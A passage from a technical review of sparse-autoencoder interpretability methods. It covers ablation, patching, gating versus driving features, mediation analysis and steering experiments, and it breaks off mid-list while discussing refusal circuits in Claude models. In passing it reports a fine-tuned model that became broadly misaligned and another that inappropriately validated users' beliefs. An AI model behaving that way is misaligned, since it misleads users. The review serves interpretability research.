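Heimersheim and Nanda discuss patching, which means copying an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If we copy a fiction feature's value from a report into a story and a behaviour disappears, the original value was necessary for that behaviour. If we copy the value from a story into a report and the behaviour appears, the story's value was sufficient to produce it. Ablation also tests necessity, and steering also tests sufficiency, though steering often uses strengths that no real document would produce.

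A feature can pass one test and fail the other, depending on how it combines with the rest of the model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three basic ways in which components combine, named after logic circuits. For two components A and B, the tests come out as follows:

| How A and B combine | Remove A when both are on | Add A when both are off |
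|---|---|---|
| AND (both needed) | Effect disappears | No effect |
| OR (either is enough) | No change | Effect appears |
| ADDER (contributions add up) | Effect shrinks | Part of the effect appears |

A driver belongs to an ADDER because it contributes the same amount whatever the other component does. In an AND or OR, the components interact, so the effect of one depends on the other.

In an OR arrangement, an important feature can look like a label under ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that do little until another component fails, then take over part of its job. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. SAEs may add to this problem by splitting concepts. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one, and eleven in the largest. If a fiction feature similarly splits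 into features for thrillers, fairy tales and so on, ablating one may do very little while the others remain. A null result from ablating a single feature is therefore weak evidence that it is a label, and ablating the whole family at once is a better test. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient-based estimates of removal miss OR arrangements entirely, so attribution doesn't solve this problem.

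An experimenter can mistake a gate for a label when a behaviour requires two conditions at once. Suppose a model refuses only when it is in a chat and the request is harmful. Steering the chat feature on harmless text would produce no refusals, and an experimenter who ran only that test would wrongly call the feature a label.

### Telling a gate from a driver

A gate is an interaction between a feature and some other part of the prompt. For refusal, the other part is whether the request is harmful. Let R be the refusal rate, with the feature either on (left as it was) or off (ablated). The interaction is

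$$I = \big(R_{\text{harmful, on}} - R_{\text{harmful, off}}\big) - \big(R_{\text{benign, on}} - R_{\text{benign, off}}\big)$$

The following numbers are invented:

| Role of the feature | Refusals before ablation (harmful / benign) | Refusals after ablation (harmful / benign) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 80% / 5% | 80% / 5% | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Gate | 80% / 5% | 20% / 5% | 60 − 0 = 60 points |
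| Driver | 80% / 65% | 20% / 5% | 60 − 60 = 0 |

The gate and the driver end up at the same rates, and both lose 60 points on harmful requests, so only the benign requests distinguish them.

The driver's refusal rate on benign requests starts at 65% so that it has room to fall. Real tests often lack that room, since most models refuse few benign requests. Suppose a feature is a pure driver on the log-odds scale, adding a constant amount to the log-odds of refusing, ln(p/(1 − p)), whatever the request. If ablating it takes harmful refusals from 80% to 20%, it removes 2.77 from the log-odds, and benign refusals fall from 5% to about 0.3%. In percentage points the interaction is 60 − 4.7, or about 55, which looks much like a gate. With 20 benign prompts, the expected result is about one refusal before ablation and none after, so the experiment could hardly distinguish a driver from a gate. It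 helps to use benign prompts that the model often refuses, such as questions about how to kill a computer process, and to report the result in both log-odds and percentage points.

### How much of a genre's effect passes through one feature

A related question is how much of the difference between two genres depends on a particular feature. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's continuations contain swearing in 40% of stories and 5% of reports. When an experimenter sets the fiction feature in stories to its usual value in reports, the rate in stories falls to 30%. The share of the genre's effect that passes through the feature is

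$$\frac{40 - 30}{40 - 5} = \frac{10}{35} \approx 29\%$$

The other 25 points reach the output by other routes. The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect into an indirect part that passes through an intermediate variable and a direct part that doesn't. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) was an early application to language models and measured how much of a model's gender bias passes through particular neurons and attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens).

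The 29% already includes any interaction between the feature and the rest of the story. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how to separate it. Write Y(text, feature) for the rate when the text comes from one genre and the feature's value from either. The ablation above measures

$$\text{NIE} = Y(\text{story},\text{story}) - Y(\text{story},\text{report}) = 40 - 30 = 10$$

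NIE stands for natural indirect effect. Now suppose that giving reports the story value of the feature raises their rate only from 5% to 7%. This measures the pure indirect effect:

$$\text{PIE} = Y(\text{report},\text{story}) - Y(\text{report},\text{report}) = 7 - 5 = 2$$

The interaction is 10 − 2 = 8 points, calculated as for refusal but with the rest of the text in place of the harmful request. The feature accounts for 2 of the 35 points (6%) by itself, and for 10 points (29%) only when the rest of the text is also a story. Most of the effect measured by the ablation was therefore gating, which the 29% figure alone would not show.

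Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that such interactions can be large in a real model, GPT-2 small. The model must finish a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. They measure how far the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one. Restoring one attention head in a corrupted run raised this difference by 2.575, but removing the same head from a normal run lowered it by only 0.294. Other heads that detect repeated names had almost no effect when restored alone, although removing them hurt performance.

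The shares of several components need not add up to 100%, because components interact. In the same model, disabling the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the score difference by 4.75, while disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The total for ten fiction features could similarly be far too high or too low if their shares were simply added.

Interactions also tend to matter more when the two prompts are very different. When the researchers changed one word from singular to plural, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by NIE and by PIE gave nearly the same order (correlation 0.996). When they replaced all the names in the sentence about the store, the correlation fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and was 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. A story and a report may differ in almost every word, so measuring both effects matters more in studies of genre features than in most others.

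### An early gate: the German neuron

The clearest small example of a gate is a neuron, not an SAE feature. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) describes it in Pythia 70M, a small model with 70 million parameters. The neuron is active on German text and separates German from English with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Some neurons in later layers recognise short sequences of tokens that are common in German and predict how they continue, but they activate only if the German neuron is active too.

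The researchers ablated the German neuron by fixing it at its average value on English text. The model's loss on German text rose by more than 10%. The loss more than doubled on 189 German three-token sequences that the researchers had selected because the neuron mattered for them.

They then split the effect in two. For the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but restored the activations of all later layers from a normal run, so that only its immediate contribution to the output changed. For the indirect effect, they did the reverse. The direct effect raised the probability of common German tokens, which makes the neuron a driver of German words. For the selected sequences, most of the effect was indirect and passed through later neurons. Those later neurons need both the German context and the right sequence of tokens, which makes the ablated neuron a gate for those completions. An indirect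 effect alone wouldn't show gating, since a driver can also work through later layers.

The neuron's role changed during training. Early on, it already identified German well, but ablating it made little difference, so it was close to being a label. Ablation raised the loss on German text by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by over 10% at checkpoint 100. The model had also learned the German sequences before they depended on the neuron. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the gate helps by preventing these sequences from activating falsely in other languages.

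One study found 229 neurons that accurately detected German text at some point in training. Most had no noticeable effect on the model's loss when ablated one at a time. Other components compensating for the ablated neuron may explain part of this, but the model doesn't necessarily use a feature just because it detects legal prose with 95% accuracy.

### Active features and effective features

In large models too, the most active SAE features are often not the ones with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how much each active feature contributed to the answer "Sacramento" over "Albany". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. The features for California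 and the Los Angeles Lakers had some of the largest effects but ranked only 97th and 70th by activity.

Across this prompt and one about a character's feelings, attribution correlated with ablation effects at about 0.81, and activity at 0.12. Templeton and colleagues describe the basketball prompt as somewhat cherry-picked. It also asks for a single fact, and the ablations were at single tokens, so the figures may differ for context features. But there's no obvious reason why activity should be a better guide for them. A fiction feature that is strongly active throughout a story could present the same problem as the 229 neurons.

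Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared choosing features by attribution with choosing them by activity, using whole answers. They took an OpenAI model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. From a dictionary of about two million features, they selected the 100 whose attribution differed most between the bad and good answers, and the 100 whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. They then steered each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new answers.

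More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the models towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The result was the same in a second case with 148 pairs, in which the model sometimes validated a user's beliefs inappropriately. The same feature, labelled "provocative", ranked first by attribution in both cases. The comparison is a fair test of attribution, not just a check of its arithmetic, because steering is a different intervention from the one attribution approximates.

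The comparison doesn't distinguish drivers from gates, because each grade measures whether the behaviour became more or less common overall. Attribution could help distinguish them using little compute. If a feature gates refusal, it should have high attribution for refusals of harmful requests and low attribution for the occasional refusal of a benign one. A researcher could rank every feature in a dictionary by that difference and run the full test on the best candidates.

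### Features that read and features that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose a quick way to find features that affect output. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens whose scores its direction would raise most if it fed straight into the model's output. Call this list ℓ. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens, T, that are on the list:

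$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they steer the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token with the best rank r among the |V| tokens in the vocabulary. If its probability is p, then

$$S_{\text{out}} = \Big[\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)p\Big]_{\text{steered}} - \Big[\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)p\Big]_{\text{unsteered}}$$

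A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced fluent sentences about hair.

Among 100 random features from each layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, those with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the network, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. Few features scored high on both. In the middle layers, both scores tended to be low.

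Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times better on AxBench, a steering benchmark. This figure compares their filtered results with the benchmark's published scores. Their own rerun without the filter also beat the published scores, reaching 0.293 and 0.387 on the two layers tested. Adding the filter raised these to 0.546 and 0.470, improvements by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

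The output score is a poor way to look for genre gates. The prompt "In my experience," contains no harmful request or dubious claim for a gate to act on, so a perfect gate could score zero. The input score isn't much help either, because a contract feature that fires on commas would score low even if it detected contracts perfectly. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o both come from the middle layer, where low scores on both measures are normal.

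Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, offer a better clue to what middle-layer features do. They read a feature's role from the model's weights, without running any text. Comparing the feature's encoder weights with the vectors for input tokens shows which tokens would switch it on. Comparing its decoder direction with the output weights shows which tokens it promotes. They also check how the feature affects attention in the next layer. In attention, each position forms a query and compares it with the keys of earlier positions to decide where to draw information from. For an attention head with d dimensions, the score between feature i in the query and feature j in the key is

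$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where **q**ᵢ and **k**ⱼ are the two features' directions after the head's query and key weights have transformed them.

About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 passed the test for promoting a coherent group of tokens, though that share depends on a threshold chosen by inspection. The features were most involved in attention in the middle layers of both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

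Liu and Deng checked these predictions by setting features to zero on the prompts that activated them most. They compared each feature with a control feature that had a direction of similar length and fired at the same position. For features that promote tokens, zeroing the feature changed the predicted token's score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. For features that concentrate a query's attention on a few keys, the effect on attention was typically 43 to 2,161 times that of the control. For features that attract attention as keys, it was 9 to 37 times.

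A feature could plausibly gate behaviour through attention. For example, a chat feature could make the final position attend more to dangerous words in a request, so the feature would have a large effect when the request contains such words and very little otherwise. Liu and Deng measured attention only in the next layer, so their results don't show that any feature gates refusal or another norm-relevant behaviour.

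### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues study how consistent a feature's effect is across prompts. They call a feature value-like if it carries fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. They tested both kinds in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each.

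The pointer-like features came from four tasks that depend on the prompt: copying a word, matching words to arbitrary labels, applying made-up rules, and translating from examples. A feature qualified if it was active in at least 90% of the prompts the model got right on a task. This gave 239 features, with each feature counted once for every task that selected it. The value-like features came from a task on the countries of cities, and there were thousands of them.

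Ablating the pointer-like features reduced accuracy by 4 to 82 percentage points across the tasks and types of SAE, and in every case by more than ablating similarly active random features did. In one SAE, ablating nine pointer-like features reduced accuracy at matching words to labels from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random features left it at 93.6% on average.

They then removed one feature at a time in up to 64 prompts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If **v**₁, …, **v**ₙ are these changes, each scaled to length one, their consistency is the average similarity between pairs:

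$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_k$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature always pushes the output in the same direction. Of the 239 pointer-like features, only three had such a consistent effect, three more had effects confined to a few directions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of these categories. Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, only 25 had a consistent single direction, but between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects that followed some simpler pattern, usually in several dimensions. These results come from a single layer of one small model and mostly artificial tasks.

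A genre feature that gates behaviour should be closer to the pointer-like kind, because its effect depends on what else is in the prompt. For example, a feature that makes a model hedge unsupported claims in legal briefs has to change different words for different claims. Refusal may be an exception because refusals tend to begin with the same few words. A gate for refusal could therefore push the output in the same direction every time, strongly for harmful requests and hardly at all for benign ones. The consistency measure doesn't account for the size of each change, so it could group such a gate with features that have one fixed effect. Hoang and colleagues report variation in size separately, which would be the measure to use for refusal.

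## What a single steering experiment can miss

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering that one feature at one strength and reading the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, treat this test as one cell in a table. The columns are steering strengths, positive and negative. The rows are the things being steered: the feature alone, several related features together, or a random direction that disturbs the model by the same amount. They filled in much of this table for features tied to one register, and they changed their view of what the features do after seeing the results in the other cells.

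### A register for introspection

The register appears when small chat models answer introspective questions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B twenty such questions ("what fascinates you?") and twenty practical tasks, such as writing recipes, and collected 50 or 100 answers to each. The introspective answers repeatedly used a narrow vocabulary, a pattern the researchers call register collapse. In Qwen, 82% of the introspective answers contained at least one of eight nouns such as "consciousness", "existence" and "meaning", compared with 0.3% of the practical answers. Gemma's introspective answers were mostly about being an AI and not a human, and Llama's were about science and what AI can do.

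To find features behind the register, they sorted the answers into three pools: introspective answers that used its vocabulary (A), introspective answers that didn't (B), and practical answers (C). They then scored each feature i by

$$s_i = \frac{z_i^{AB} + z_i^{AC}}{2}$$

where $z_i^{AB}$ is the feature's average activation in A minus its average in B, rescaled so that these differences have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the dictionary, and $z_i^{AC}$ is the same for A and C. Comparing A with B helps to exclude features that only detect an introspective question. But a feature that just responds to the word "consciousness" would still score well, so the ranking can't show that a feature causes the register.

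They therefore steered each model's top feature by adding c times the feature's direction at every token. The table shows how many answers used the register's vocabulary.

| Model | Introspective answers, unsteered | Introspective answers, feature suppressed | Practical answers, feature amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93% | 9% | 53–73% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 17% | text broke down first |
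| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 40% | 50–80% |

Amplifying the feature in Qwen and Llama introduced the register into recipes and explanations of car engines, so the feature appears to cause it. The Llama result is more convincing because most of the amplified text stayed fluent. An experimenter who stopped here would label Qwen's top feature "philosophy of mind" and have a successful steering result to support that label.

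### One direction, two voices

Another Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in answers where the model denied having thoughts or emotions. Suppressing it made disclaimers less common, as expected, but so did amplifying it, which should not happen if the feature only controls disclaimers. On eight questions about the model's identity, 87.5% of unsteered answers contained a disclaimer. The rate fell to 3% at c = −1000, 34% at +500 and zero at +1000. At +500, the model often answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead.

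That voice was fluent in only 12 of 96 answers, which repeated no five-word phrase and used a reasonable range of words. Without steering, 89 of 96 answers met both criteria.

The result in Gemma is cleaner. When the researchers suppressed a feature with a similar label, the share of answers written as a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, and the text stayed about as varied as before. But disclaimers fell only from 97% to 61%, so most answers used "we" and still included a disclaimer.

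A rate can fall at both extremes without there being a second voice. For a Qwen feature labelled "metaphysical questions", use of the register's vocabulary fell from 49% to 1% under strong amplification, but 89% of the strongly amplified answers were word loops or gibberish. Nobody knows how common genuine second voices are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened their top 50 Qwen features with a rule they fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, whose steered output was repeated tokens, and missed the disclaimer feature.

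### Three features and a random direction

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next combined the philosophy and disclaimer features with one labelled "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of the three at c = −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three produced text that was still laid out as a recipe but had lost much of its content. It was headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and had codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of quantities. They conclude that the features can substitute for one another, and that the model needs at least some of them to fill a text with sensible content.

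Suppressing three features at once is also a bigger push. The three directions have length one and pairwise cosines of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so their sum has length

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

At c = −500, the combined push has a size of about 955, close to that of a single feature at −1000. To check whether any push that large would damage a recipe, the researchers also pushed the model in 50 random directions at −1000. In the table, "placeholder text" means made-up codes like those in the soup recipe, and the standard detector flags repetition and very short answers. Variety is the ratio of distinct words to all words, relative to unsteered text.

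| Push | Placeholder text | Flagged by the standard detector | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, c = −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone, c = −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Random directions, c = −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |

In Qwen, the 95% confidence intervals for placeholder text are 4.8–18.7% for the three features and 0.11–0.54% for random directions, so the size of the push alone can't explain this failure. But random pushes set off the standard detector twice as often as the three features did, so the Qwen result shows a difference in the kind of damage, not the total amount. In the other two models, the features caused more damage overall. The detector flagged 58% of Gemma's practical answers when the researchers amplified three features together, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of the same size. When they suppressed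 three features in Llama, the figures were 21% and zero.

The evidence that the three features matter *jointly* is weaker. In Qwen, the interval for the three features overlaps slightly with the interval for one feature at a matched size. In Llama, suppressing one feature with a push of matched size damaged 12.5% of practical answers, and the interval for that result overlaps heavily with the interval for all three features.

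Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed five sets of three unrelated Qwen features that are active in practical answers. None of the 360 answers contained placeholder text, which suggests that something about the original three matters. But the standard detector flagged between 8% and 54% of the answers, depending on the set. An experimenter who used only that detector would have concluded that the unrelated features were more important for writing recipes than the original three.

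### Why coherence checks passed bad text

The standard detector for degraded text flags an answer only if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. Steered text often degrades by repeating phrases instead, as when Qwen wrote "I ponder on the nature of" again and again with slightly different endings. Amplifying the three Qwen features at +500 reduced the variety of words in practical answers to 35% of normal, but the detector flagged none of those answers.

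Another common check measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model. This favours repetition, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. The repeated tokens that the 50-feature screen flagged had only 1.3 times the average log-loss per token of normal text, whereas the contemplative voice had 6.8 times. A filter based on this measure would therefore remove the contemplative voice but keep the repetition.

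Measuring variety can also mislead. In one of the unrelated sets, the answers were more varied than normal, yet the detector flagged 54% of them. Some genres, such as contracts and numbered instructions, repeat phrases by convention, so steered text needs to be compared with unsteered text of the same genre.

### Pushes that no document would produce

Templeton and colleagues had to clamp features beyond their natural range to get interesting results, and the pushes in the grid are much larger than the features' natural activations. The philosophy feature's average activation was about 12 higher in answers that used the register than in practical answers. If its direction in the dictionary has a length near one, as is usual for this kind of SAE, then c = −1000 is a push more than 80 times as large as that difference.

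Suppression in these experiments goes further than ablation. An SAE feature's strength can't fall below zero, so any steering beyond the amount needed to cancel the feature moves the activations somewhere that switching it off never would. This weakens the claim that the three features compensate for one another, because the experiment didn't test what happens when they are merely absent. A better test would set each feature to zero separately, then all three together.

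When an experiment ablates only one feature, other features can compensate and hide its role. A signal may also be spread across layers. In one of its baselines, *REINS* (2026), a paper on strengthening refusal with SAE features, edits features in several layers because a single edit is too small for a refusal signal that is spread out this way.

Steering one feature also separates it from the features that are normally active with it. Legal documents tend to use formal language, so a feature for legal documents is often active alongside features for formal wording. Turning on the first without the others creates a state that later layers may rarely have received as input. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes such states as possibly "ungrammatical" to the model.

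The Anthropic study, an early attempt to measure the side effects of steering, tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering factors between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on general knowledge, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. Even within that range, steering a feature could affect other subjects. Raising the steering factor for a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself. Some broad effects were beneficial, as features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested.

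Anthropic steered the user's question as well as the model's answer, which makes the results harder to interpret. If an experimenter amplifies a fiction feature across a whole chat and the model refuses less often, the feature may have changed how the model represents the request or how it responds. Steering only the answer would help separate the two.

### Features that match a concept but never fire

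Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested SAEs on a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal found the SAE feature with the most similar direction, ignoring sign, and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as a match. In a good SAE, all 22 had a match, but two of the matching SAE features never fired when the true feature was present.

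In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 closest features never fired. The paper's abstract presents this as 77% of the features that met the 0.90 threshold. That can't be right, because the paper also reports that only about 11% of features in such an SAE met the threshold. Most of the 17 were poor matches. In a more tightly controlled rerun, 18 features met the threshold in the degraded SAE, and three of their matches never fired. In the good SAE, two out of 22 again never fired.

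The two failures in the good SAE were nearly perfect matches, with cosines above 0.999. The toy network had stored pairs of true features as opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned one feature per line. Since ReLU removes negative values, each of these SAE features could fire for only one member of its pair. Ablating it had no effect on the other member, but steering it backwards raised the other member's output by 203 times the average change elsewhere in one case and 310 times in the other. If a model stored fiction and reporting this way, an SAE feature might seem irrelevant to reporting when ablated but still control it when steered.

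Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts. Only seven had a matching feature, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those features never fired. Seven features are too few to estimate a rate for real models, but counting how often a feature fires on the relevant texts takes little compute and is worth doing before any ablation.

### Do SAE features steer better than simple methods?

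*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma 2 features and tried to make the models include each concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

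Averaged over two layers in each of two models, SAE steering scored 0.165 and prompting scored 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. Even difference-in-means, which steers along the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept, scored higher than the SAEs, at 0.239. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the SAE features that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

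Other groups found SAEs disappointing for detection too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from the same year, compared classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks and found that SAEs did not consistently outperform simple baselines. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs were worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers, at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The team then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

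Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of their result, because automated labelling tends to miss abstract concepts. Arad and colleagues replied in May 2025 that the benchmark had used the wrong features for steering. They kept only features whose directions strongly affected the output. The scores below are for the larger Gemma model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
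| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selecting features brings SAE scores close to LoRA's at layer 20. However, each concept in the benchmark comes from a particular feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. The higher score is therefore less encouraging for someone who needs to steer one particular behaviour than for someone who wants any feature that steers well.

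Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the labels instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums and matched features to users' tags for the posts, such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, the features then scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still below prompting. They also used a test for output effects from Arad and colleagues, but dropping it made only a modest difference.

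This is a fairly strong reply to the claim that SAE features can't steer, but a weaker one to the claim that simpler methods are better. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun it. They describe steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for research than for products. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) supports their caution. It compared Goodfire's Auto Steer tool with prompting on 14 steering requests and found that feature steering substantially degraded performance even when it achieved the intended behaviour.

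Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that critics and supporters of SAEs are both partly right because they use SAEs for different tasks. The negative results come from tasks where the researcher wants to detect or produce a concept chosen in advance. SAEs do better when the concept is unknown, as when a researcher asks which properties of a headline predict how many readers it attracts. An unreliable feature does less harm in that case because the researcher can check the suggested concept by other means.

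That division suits the study of genre features, because a researcher can use an SAE to find candidates and then test them with interventions. Prompting scores higher, but a genre feature may still matter inside the model, since a prompt such as "write this as a story" might work partly by activating a fiction feature. The benchmark also mostly tests whether an answer mentions a given topic, which is easier to judge than whether a model hedges an unsupported claim.

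### Judging a claim about a genre feature

A good label score is not enough, because networks with random weights can produce similar ones, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* showed. A claim that a genre feature controls some behaviour is more credible if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does the feature fire throughout ordinary documents of the genre, and stay quiet in other genres on the same topic?
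2. Did the researchers report the feature's natural range, and does the effect appear within it?
3. Did they try several strengths in both directions, and ablate the feature as well as steer it?
4. Did random directions and unrelated SAE features, with pushes of the same size, fail to produce the effect?
5. If ablating the feature did nothing, did they also ablate related features together?
6. Did they vary the rest of the prompt, for example with harmful and harmless requests, so that a gate would look different from a driver?
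7. Did they test unrelated tasks, measure repetition and variety, and read a sample of the outputs?
8. Did they choose the feature and its strength on different prompts from the ones they report?

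## Chat-format features, refusal and the assistant persona

A language model has no user to refuse when it is continuing a web page, but when it answers as a chat assistant, its developers want it to decline dangerous requests and admit when it doesn't know something. Features that track the chat setting could control both behaviours, and researchers at Anthropic have traced in some detail how they might do so.

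### Dialogue features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found several features that fire on a wide variety of prompts in the Human/Assistant format, in which labels mark who is speaking. Three of them come from the smallest Sonnet dictionary:

| Feature | Published label | Ordinary text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1M/80091 | Dialogue speakers / assistants | Interviews and scripts with labelled speakers |
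| 1M/761524 | Chat bots | Exchanges with Alexa and other bots |
| 1M/546766 | Dialogue | Interviews, subtitles and reported conversations |

The SAE learned these features from text without any Human/Assistant chats, so Sonnet seems to represent a chat partly with directions it also uses for interviews and film scripts.

Feature 1M/80091 fires most reliably on chats, and Templeton and colleagues speculate that it is important for Sonnet's assistant persona. As part of their evidence, they clamped the feature to minus two times its maximum and asked Sonnet who it was. It answered, "I am a person who is here to help you," whereas it normally answered that it was an AI made by Anthropic.

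One printed answer to one question is weak evidence. It doesn't show how often steering changes the answer, and there is no comparison with a random steering vector of the same size. The feature was clamped to a negative value, which no text could produce, so the steering may have activated an opposing concept instead of switching off the assistant persona. The steered answer is still polite and helpful, so only the claim about identity clearly changed. At best, the result shows that the feature influences how the model describes itself, but its role in refusal is unknown.

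The researchers also asked Sonnet four questions about itself, such as how it felt, and excluded the features that fired on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts, robots, insincere claims to be fine, and fictional characters who realise that they are fictional. These labels describe only the inputs that activate the features, and finding out how the features affect Sonnet's answers would require intervening on them. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for emotions might be active because the model is about to deny having any.

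When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, attribution showed that the feature contributing most to the word "cannot" in the refusal was a general one for harmful content. That feature fires on text about drugs, slurs and violence, and isn't a chat feature. A refusal presumably needs information about both the content and the setting, and a dictionary for a single layer can't show how a model combines them.

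### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the combination across layers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Each layer of such a model contains attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons process the information at each position. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. The transcoder's features can therefore stand in for the MLP's neurons.

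In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can write to that layer's MLP output and to those of all later layers. Leaving out biases, the predicted output at layer ℓ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k\le \ell} W^{(k\to\ell)}\,\mathbf{f}^{(k)}$$

where **f**⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the strengths of the features that read from layer k, and the columns of W⁽ᵏ→ℓ⁾ are the directions they write at layer ℓ. The Haiku transcoder has 30 million features.

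The researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder, add error terms for whatever it misses, and keep the attention patterns from the original run. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one and to the output. They prune the resulting attribution graph and simplify it by grouping features with related meanings, then test it by changing groups of features in the original model.

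Attribution graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The graphs also can't explain why the model attends to particular tokens, so they would miss a chat feature that controls refusal by changing attention.

### "Can't answer" by default

Outside a chat, Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Michael Batkin is a made-up name. When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model apologised and said that it couldn't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference with this circuit:

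1. Features that fire on almost any Human/Assistant prompt excite a group of "can't answer" features.
2. Features for unfamiliar names excite the same group.
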